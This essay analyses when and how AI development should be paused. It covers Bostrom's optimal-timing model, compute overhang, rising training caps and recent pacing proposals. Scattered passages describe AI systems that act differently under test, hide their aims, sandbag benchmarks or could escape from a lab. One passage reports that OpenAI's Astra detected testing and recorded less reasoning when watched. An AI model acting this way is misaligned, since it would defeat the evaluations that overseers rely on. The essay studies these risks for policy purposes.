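Bostrom makes the most detailed mathematical case for a late pause. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and for them delay has an obvious downside. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

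He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

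which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m₀* = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch and *m₁* = 1/1400 the rate after a successful one. Let *p₀* be the probability that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and suppose that this risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so after *t* years the remaining risk is *p₀*e^(−*rt*). The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

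t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a risk that starts at 50%, the formula gives:

| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. If research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little. For example, if the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived the launch. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer achieves little.

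Bostrom then values each future year 3% less than the one before, which lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years, and adding a typical degree of aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4. These assumptions change the best delay much more when research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same discounting raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years, and doubling the quality of later life brings it back to nothing.

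Bostrom cites a simpler predecessor that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model the only aim is for humanity to survive until it has an aligned superintelligence. The cost of waiting is the chance that something else causes extinction first, at a rate of δ a year. Developers should launch when the probability that the system is aligned is growing, in proportion to its size, at exactly the rate δ. If the risk from AI falls at a constant rate *r*, they should launch once the remaining risk is down to

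δ / (δ + r)

If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait until AI risk is about 1%.

Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form. Under it, developers should launch when the remaining risk falls to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), which is about 19% for the same speed of research. The main difference is that Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, while Binder counts only extinction. If the risk starts at 50%, counting ordinary deaths shortens the best delay from about 38 years to 9.4.

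### A burst of progress once the system exists

In these models, safety research goes equally fast whether or not researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom drops that assumption in a fuller model with two phases, before and after developers have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) they could deploy. An AGI is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. In Phase 1, researchers have only theory and weaker systems. In Phase 2, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and get its help with the research. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall" of fast progress, which then slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

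The model divides Phase 2 into four parts. The last column applies these rates to a risk that stands at 50% when the system first exists:

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% or 15% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

In the first 1.3 years, the risk falls by 48%. An extra 1.3 years in Phase 1, when the risk falls by 5% a year, would lower it by only about 6%. On these assumptions, a late pause reduces the risk more than seven times as much as an early one of the same length.

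The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how long the pause should be, with all the refinements included. They also show what happens if developers can choose how quickly they reach AGI. These are the results when the risk today is 50%:

| Expected time until AGI, and fall in risk per year before it | Best pause once AGI exists | Best launch date if developers can't hurry | Best launch date if they can |
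|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 5% | 1.3 years | Year 6.3 | Year 1.3 |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.3 years | Year 6.3 | Year 4.1 |
| 10 years, 5% | 1.3 years | Year 11.3 | Year 1.3 |
| 10 years, 10% | 1.0 years | Year 11.0 | Year 4.1 |
| 20 years, 5% | 0.9 years | Year 20.9 | Year 1.3 |
| 20 years, 10% | 0.3 years | Year 20.3 | Year 4.1 |

If the risk today is 5%, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months. If the risk is 80% or more, the best plan in the two five-year scenarios involves no hurry.

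The last column shows the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the third row, AGI is ten years away. If developers don't hurry, the risk falls to about 30% by the time AGI exists and to 16% after a 1.3-year pause, and they launch in year 11.3. If they could have AGI at once and paused for the same 1.3 years, the risk at launch would be 26%, but far fewer people would have died of other causes by then. Someone alive today has about a 64% chance of being alive after the launch on the slow path and about a 72% chance on the fast one.

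The fast path is therefore better for the average living person even though it makes a catastrophe 10 percentage points more likely. Bostrom's result shows that people who consider only people alive today might accept more danger to get the benefits sooner. It doesn't show that hurrying makes AI safer, which matters because most people who want a slowdown want it to prevent the catastrophe.

Bostrom also doubts that anyone can do much to change the length of Phase 1, which depends largely on how hard AGI is to build and on competition. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause that follows.

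In one version of the model, developers also test the system as they improve it, and decide when to launch by applying a rule to the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%, because a system that keeps passing is launched early. The model assumes that a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails 30% of its tests, but a system that behaved well only during tests would pass far too often.

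### How much depends on the burst?

Nobody has measured a burst like the one in Phase 2. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate an idea, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But his advice to hurry depends on them. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year outside the burst, and use his basic model, without the refinements:

| Fall in risk during the 1.3-year burst | Best launch date if developers can hurry |
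|---|---|
| 48%, as in the paper | Year 1.3 |
| 25% | Year 4.5 |
| No faster than before | Year 8.8 |

Without a burst, developers who expected AGI in ten years would gain almost nothing by reaching it early.

A short burst of progress is plausible for failures that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made quick progress on such failures, but only in small models, and nobody has shown similar speed on problems that no test can score. For those problems, researchers might need most of the pause to find out what to look for.

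The model also assumes that the burst lowers the risk by the same proportion however much research came before it. This is doubtful, because researchers with ten more years of theory and better tools for looking inside models would probably learn more from the first months with a dangerous system. If so, developers who rushed through Phase 1 would lose the progress made in that phase and get a smaller burst. In the extreme case, Soares's example of research that takes 25 years however many people work on it, the burst would arrive before anyone had the concepts to use it.

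These doubts are about the size of the burst. Even a small burst makes time just after the system exists more valuable than time before it, but only a large one would justify building the system sooner.

### Does it matter that only living people count?

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper's premises in *Full speed ahead!*. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish concern for the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, and that this paper leaves them all out. Bostrom says so openly, but Häggström regards the disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility, because Bostrom can call the result a mere calculation whenever anyone challenges it, while others use it to justify racing ahead.

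Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what living people want. He expects that most would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey for this, but the model isn't based on surveys about AI either. His main objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

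Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. One called the perspective sociopathic and said that, by its logic, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete guide. He thinks it may be one part of a sound view, and that philosophers often learn something by working out one part at a time. Another commenter complained that the patient in the surgery comparison has no say. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it.

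He also argued that governments act as if they care more about their current citizens than about people who might live in the future. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change than on services for people alive now. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction.

Another commenter calculated how much a little concern for future generations would lengthen the delay. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is eight months, which gives the average person 1,120 expected years of life. If people would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, by Bostrom's formula. If they would give up half, they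 could wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

This result most weakens the advice to launch early, because it requires only a mild preference that most parents probably have. The advice to hurry towards AGI is just as fragile. Suppose we count only extinction, as Binder did, at 0.1% a year, and keep Bostrom's phases, a 50% risk and a ten-year wait for AGI. The best launch date is then about 63 years away. If developers skipped Phase 1, it would be about 78 years away, because they would trade ten years of fairly quick safety progress for slower progress after the burst. For someone trying to prevent extinction, hurrying makes things slightly worse.

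One commenter compared a 97% risk of everyone dying with a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. The simplest model treats the two alike, although almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk, only that life expectancy would rise even at that risk, and that his later models include some considerations that the first leaves out. He added that a lottery that kills people may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance.

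Other commenters said that the paper neglects safer ways to save lives, such as better medicine or freezing bodies for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but he doubted that many people would accept being frozen. His tables support the point about medicine. If ordinary death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 once AGI existed, the best pause in the first row of the scenario table would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom thinks AI short of superintelligence might help achieve it, which he considers another reason to pause late.

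If the recommended wait under the model is three years today, it would be two years next year, because the risk would have fallen by then. A commenter had worried that it would still be three years, so the wait would never end. Bostrom does worry about endless delay, but because people may keep putting off a frightening decision regardless of any calculation.

### Who would stop, and when?

Even people who reject Bostrom's values might accept his claim that a pause is worth most once the system exists. But acting on it requires someone to build the system and then leave it unused while competitors catch up. Soares doubted that anyone would stop so late, and OpenAI's short pauses don't show that a leading company would give up its lead.

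If Bostrom's rates are right, even a short lead is useful. By his figures, a developer would lower the risk by about 26% by using up a three-month lead, and by about 34% by using up a six-month lead. For a longer pause, its rivals would have to stop too. Bostrom suggests that two closely matched countries could both suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

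In the model, a finished system is also harmless until its developers launch it. Bostrom does favour a shorter pause if the world might become more dangerous around that time, for example through new biological weapons. But the system itself could be dangerous before launch. Astral Codex Ten notes that, on the classic view of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an AI might be able to endanger humanity from inside a closed test environment. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make this more than a theoretical worry.

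In the example that starts from a 50% risk, the remaining risk after the first 3.6 months is about 35% and falls by 25% a year. If keeping the system in a laboratory carries a further 13% yearly chance of catastrophe, the danger of waiting cancels the benefit of more research. Some further delay still helps if that chance is lower, but if it is higher, developers who must eventually launch do better to launch at once. Developers who are free to choose would then do better not to have built the system yet. An early pause avoids this problem because it keeps capability at a level where an escape would do less damage.

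The model also leaves out overhang, although Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. A late pause would add to the overhang in his earlier sense of the term, because a finished system could run on all the chips that companies installed during the pause. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at its recent rate, a 1.3-year pause would allow about seven times as many copies at launch.

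The hardest problem with a late pause is that it has to begin before an event that nobody can date. Astral Codex Ten reports that supporters of the surgical pause respond by being very conservative about both when they are near dangerous AI and how large their lead is. Being cautious about timing means planning to stop well before the estimated date. Suppose developers estimate when they will reach the dangerous threshold, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year. If they plan to stop six months before the estimated date, they have a 31% chance of crossing the threshold first. The chance falls to 16% if they plan to stop one year before, and to 2% if they plan to stop two years before.

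Stopping two years early means working with weaker systems, so researchers would miss some of the burst, or all of it if it comes only with the finished system. But stopping too late is the worse mistake, because an unaligned system may already be able to cause a catastrophe, whereas stopping too early loses only research value. Even if the months around the threshold are the most productive, developers who can't tell when those months will come should plan to stop well before they expect them.

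## Can a slowdown be designed to avoid a sudden jump?

As Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts points out, a limit on training causes a jump only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then largely catch up. To avoid a jump, a government can restrict the inputs to training so that fewer build up, or lift the limit gradually so that developers can't use all of them at once.

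A ceiling on training could end suddenly in several ways. It could expire without renewal, or developers could meet a legal condition for lifting it. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it, perhaps after a rival country demonstrated an alarming new system. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

Companies could also move abroad or hide their training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations is much harder to hide than one of 10²⁰, but any fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as the world's computing power grows, unless monitoring improves.

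### What each design lets build up

| Design | What builds up | How it ends | Can safety researchers study capable models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause on large training runs | Chips and methods | All at once, on a known date | Yes, but none better than those that existed at the start |
| Cap that rises gradually | Chips, if supply grows faster than the cap | In small steps, unless somebody repeals it | Yes, and slightly better ones each year |
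| Limits on chip production | Methods | Slowly, because factories take years to expand | Yes, and better ones for as long as existing chips allow |
| Limits that also cover algorithm research | Chips, unless the limits cover those too | Developers have to restart their research | Yes, but the rules may forbid some safety experiments |
| Halt to deployment only | Finished models that the public hasn't seen | All at once for the public | Only if companies give them access |
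| Pause by one developer | That developer's chips and methods | When the developer chooses, or when rivals get too close | Yes, including rivals' newer models if those are open to study |

Limits on chip production deal with the overhang most directly. AI Impacts notes that the overhang objection clearly doesn't apply to measures that raise the cost of computing power, since these don't leave developers a growing stock of chips to use later. But such limits take a long time to work. If companies gave up their other work, the tenfold reserve in their largest systems would let training runs keep growing at the normal rate for nearly a year and a half without new chips.

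A ban on algorithm research could greatly reduce the rebound. In the earlier example, where usable computing power doubled each year, the catch-up share was 0.66 if algorithms kept improving at their normal speed and 0.26 if they didn't improve at all. But such a ban is hard to enforce. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the important innovations with no more than eight chips. The ban could also block useful work, because researchers who train a model to be honest use many of the same techniques as those who train one to write better code.

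A halt to deployment does not slow developers much, because they can still train new models and learn from them. But society faces a sudden jump in AI capabilities when companies release several generations' worth of progress at once.

Delaying model releases may also make it easier for one country to keep its restrictions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. If that is right, the United States would have less reason to abandon its limits in a panic.

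A company that slows down alone has the strongest reasons to end its slowdown early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers.

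Two common objections to a company's pause, that it creates an overhang and that it loses the company its lead, conflict with each other. If the company can catch up fully when it resumes, it loses little of its lead in capability, so a permanent loss of the lead would mean it did not fully catch up. AI Impacts points out that the same facts about progress determine whether a pause creates an overhang and whether it uses up a company's lead.

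### A cap that rises every year

A rising cap lets developers use some of the new computing power as it arrives. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the yearly limit is

10^0.2 ≈ 1.58

or growth of 58%. The largest permitted run would double every 18 months and grow a hundredfold in a decade. Nardo modelled the target on the goal of limiting global warming to 2°C, which gave countries and companies something to coordinate on even when they disagreed about reasons and policies.

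The schedule starts from 10²⁴ operations at the beginning of 2022. Nardo chose a date in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by dragging out the negotiations. Under it, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A run of 10²⁷ operations would not be allowed until 2037. One commenter thought that countries and companies without a GPT-4 of their own would never accept such a baseline, since they would be "2nd-class entities until 2029". Another replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked even though it let some countries keep their weapons. A cap adopted now would probably need a later starting point.

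The main objection is that the cap would leave a gap between the computing power developers have and what they are allowed to use. A commenter argued that a rogue developer could easily rush ahead unless the limit rose slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Others pointed out that a limit that doubles every 18 months already meets that condition.

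However, Moore's law is the wrong comparison while companies are also buying many more chips. The next table shows how far usable computing power would exceed the permitted amount after five years if the two started equal. It uses the same growth rates as those used earlier for a pause.

| Growth in usable computing power per year | Gap after a five-year freeze | Gap after five years of a rising cap |
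|---|---|---|
| 1.49×, if only chips improve | 7× | None |
| 2× | 32× | 3× |
| 2.5×, in line with new chip sales | 98× | 10× |
| 3.3×, in line with the largest data centre | 391× | 39× |

The gap widens unless budgets stay fixed, but it ends up only a tenth as large as after a freeze, because the cap rises tenfold in five years.

The earlier example, in which the threshold is four years away and the safety research rate doubles with each year's worth of capability, shows how much this could help. Suppose that training runs would normally grow fivefold a year, that usable computing power doubles each year under any limit, and that developers use up the gap as soon as a limit ends. Leaving algorithms aside, the results are:

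| Policy | Total safety research | Developers reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.6 units | Year 4 |
| Five-year freeze, then no limit | 21.7 units | Year 6.9 |
| Five years of a rising cap, then no limit | 25.2 units | Year 6.9 |
| Five-year freeze, then growth at the normal speed | 26.6 units | Year 9 |
| Rising cap until the threshold | 75.6 units | Year 14 |

The freeze in the second row and the rising cap in the third delay dangerous AI by the same amount, because developers have the same chips when the limits end. But under the cap, researchers study better models in the meantime, and developers then jump ahead by about nine months of progress instead of 26. A freeze can also do well if the government controls how it ends (fourth row). The last row is by far the best for safety research, but it requires the cap to last 14 years.

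Without a cap, training runs might grow more slowly than the example assumes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses an overall growth rate of about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cap would slow growth to a third of its uncapped speed on a logarithmic scale, instead of 29%.

Better algorithms complicate the choice. If the cap counted only operations and algorithms improved threefold a year, capability would rise at about 58% of its normal speed. Nardo anticipated this by applying the limit to what amounts to effective compute. But a regulator who adjusted for algorithms every year would have to cut the permitted number of operations by about 47% each time, even though the cap is supposed to rise.

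The stricter rule would control capability better but create a much larger overhang. If chips double and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then lifting the stricter limit after five years would let developers do a run nearly 780 times as large as the limit, counting better methods, compared with about 3 times under the looser rule. Any limit that holds capability down while its inputs keep growing creates an overhang. To avoid a sudden jump, the regulator has to slow the inputs, let developers use some of the gains, or keep the limit in place.

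A commenter suggested limiting capability directly, by adjusting the cap whenever average scores on a basket of benchmarks rose too fast, as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The commenter later noticed that this would encourage developers to move into areas the basket didn't cover. It would also fail if models deliberately did badly on the tests.

Another commenter asked why the limit should rise on a schedule at all, and preferred to wait until people understood AI better. The argument for a schedule is that it avoids a large backlog, but the limit would then keep rising even if safety research had stalled.

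### Would a long pause ever end?

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump people should expect when it ends. They may then be too afraid to end it, so it lasts longer and the expected jump grows again. A pause meant to be temporary could become an indefinite ban that no one chose.

Under the last table's assumptions, each year of a freeze adds about five months of progress to the jump. Ending a freeze after a little over nine years would take developers straight to the danger threshold. A government that knew this would be reckless to lift the freeze in one step.

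Even without an overhang, governments might struggle to decide that it was safe to resume. A system that hides its aims could behave well under close examination, so a pause that required proof of safety before ending might last for decades. Meanwhile, enforcement would have to become more intrusive, because a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve.

Heninger gives political reasons to expect temporary rules to last. Legislators have more incentive to pass rules than to repeal them, a tendency called the "regulatory ratchet". When a temporary ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and now defends the status quo, while the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence. Laws that expire automatically could correct this, but they are uncommon.

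In Heninger's example, the US National Academy of Sciences called in 1974 for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines but kept a ban on certain experiments. Some of the guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt. Similarly, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and this became part of a complete phase-out.

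The DNA case supports a pause more than Heninger suggests. The halt was short, scientists used it to work out rules, and research resumed under those rules, which made a sudden release of the delayed work less likely. Supporters of a controlled exit want roughly the same for AI.

The overhang objection is therefore weaker if a pause is likely to persist. A permanent rule never produces a jump, and a rule that leaves strict controls in place when it ends probably produces a smaller jump. A critic can consistently argue that every long pause will turn out badly, either by lasting forever or by ending in a sudden jump, but not that the same pause will do both. The two outcomes would also harm different people. A permanent ban would deprive people of medical and economic benefits, while a jump would increase the risk of a catastrophe.

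Supporters of a long pause reply that a pause has failed if a jump follows it. They say a successful pause would stop the build-up of chips and methods, and would last until people agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. They therefore see the danger of a jump as a reason to design the pause well.

The reply is right that a bad version of a policy doesn't discredit a good one, but a government that begins a pause can't be sure which version it will get. In the model's immediate two-year pause, researchers gain 2 units if progress resumes at its old speed and lose 2.3 if developers regain all the lost progress in a sudden jump. If these are the only possible outcomes, the pause is worth starting only if the chance of a jump is below about 46%. That threshold is higher if developers would regain only part of the lost progress. If they regained 43% of it, researchers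 would be slightly better off even if the jump were certain.

A law could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by specifying from the start how a pause will end. AI Impacts recommends thinking about what comes after a ceiling, and prefers safety audits of training runs or a gradually rising limit to a ceiling that ends all at once. A gradual exit might also resolve the dilemma, since people who don't expect a jump have less reason to postpone the end of a pause. But the government would have to keep its monitoring system after the pause, when the pressure to dismantle it will be strongest.

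### What current proposals assume

MIRI's proposed treaty, published in November 2025, is the most restrictive of the current plans. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe, so it sets no date when developers could expect to catch up.

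This design addresses the overhang objection by restricting several inputs together. It also depends on safety research making enough progress without more capable models, which is more plausible for theory than for research on supervising stronger systems. Its weakness is that if the treaty collapsed after several years, the countries with the most remaining chips could resume first and would have a strong reason to hurry.

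Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, find three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good way to address the danger. None of these claims requires a particular view of the overhang. But preparation could make an overhang easier to manage, because a government with working monitoring tools could choose a gradual limit, while one acting in an emergency might only have a crude ban available. A prepared government could also wait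 longer before acting, which matters to people who think a late pause is worth more than an early one.

Axios reports that soon after the letter appeared, OpenAI's Altman said AI might have to advance more slowly so that society had time to "harden". Improving computer security is one obvious use for that time, and much of that work doesn't require more capable models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei accepts a version of premise 1. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then could barely deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that researchers have models worth studying, he wants "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels.

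Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries, and finally governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. Training would continue throughout, so developers would use at least some new chips and methods as they arrived. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a set capability level, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further or releasing it.

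Checkpoints would limit the size of a jump. A developer held at one checkpoint would accumulate chips and methods, but once it passed, it could advance only to the next checkpoint. This protection depends on the quality of the tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected around half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

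Outsiders would also find it hard to check the speed of AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects to Amodei's comparison with the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons. It argues that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could see more, but only where companies and countries let them in.

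Governments have shown little enthusiasm for a general slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Waiting periods and the replies of December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. The newest is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

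A waiting period limits the labour of AI systems, an input that chip limits and training caps mostly don't restrict. Anthropic's version exempts alignment and security work, so safety researchers can use the best model two weeks before capability researchers can. Each period applies to one model and ends automatically, so a large backlog has little chance to build up. If premise 1 is true because capable models can do safety research, this is an unusually good way to slow down.

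The delays would be short, though. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement. Even the longer wait would provide less than half of the one-year minimum that Amodei gave in September. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

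In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Developers would regain about 93 to 95% of the lost time, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. A short pause in one stage of development can therefore have a catch-up share close to 1 even if a general pause would not. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a rebound.

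Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that depend on each model's capability and safety. A research limit would also restrict the larger experiments that lead to better algorithms, so less of that progress would build up than under a cap on single training runs. But when the limit ended, companies could move chips from serving customers back to research. If negotiations for an international deal failed, the AI Futures Project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, so the pace would depend on what China did.

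Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Amodei's rules would bind a company that wanted to get around them. He expects developers could write risk reports that met the letter of the law, and says evaluators have not received all the access companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause by every relevant country would be desirable, because Amodei's stated objection is mostly about authoritarian states getting ahead.

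Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay to investors in October. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A project to make AI agents more reliable, for example, could advance both safety and capability. Without an outside check, a company could continue much of its capability research during the waiting period by labeling it safety work.
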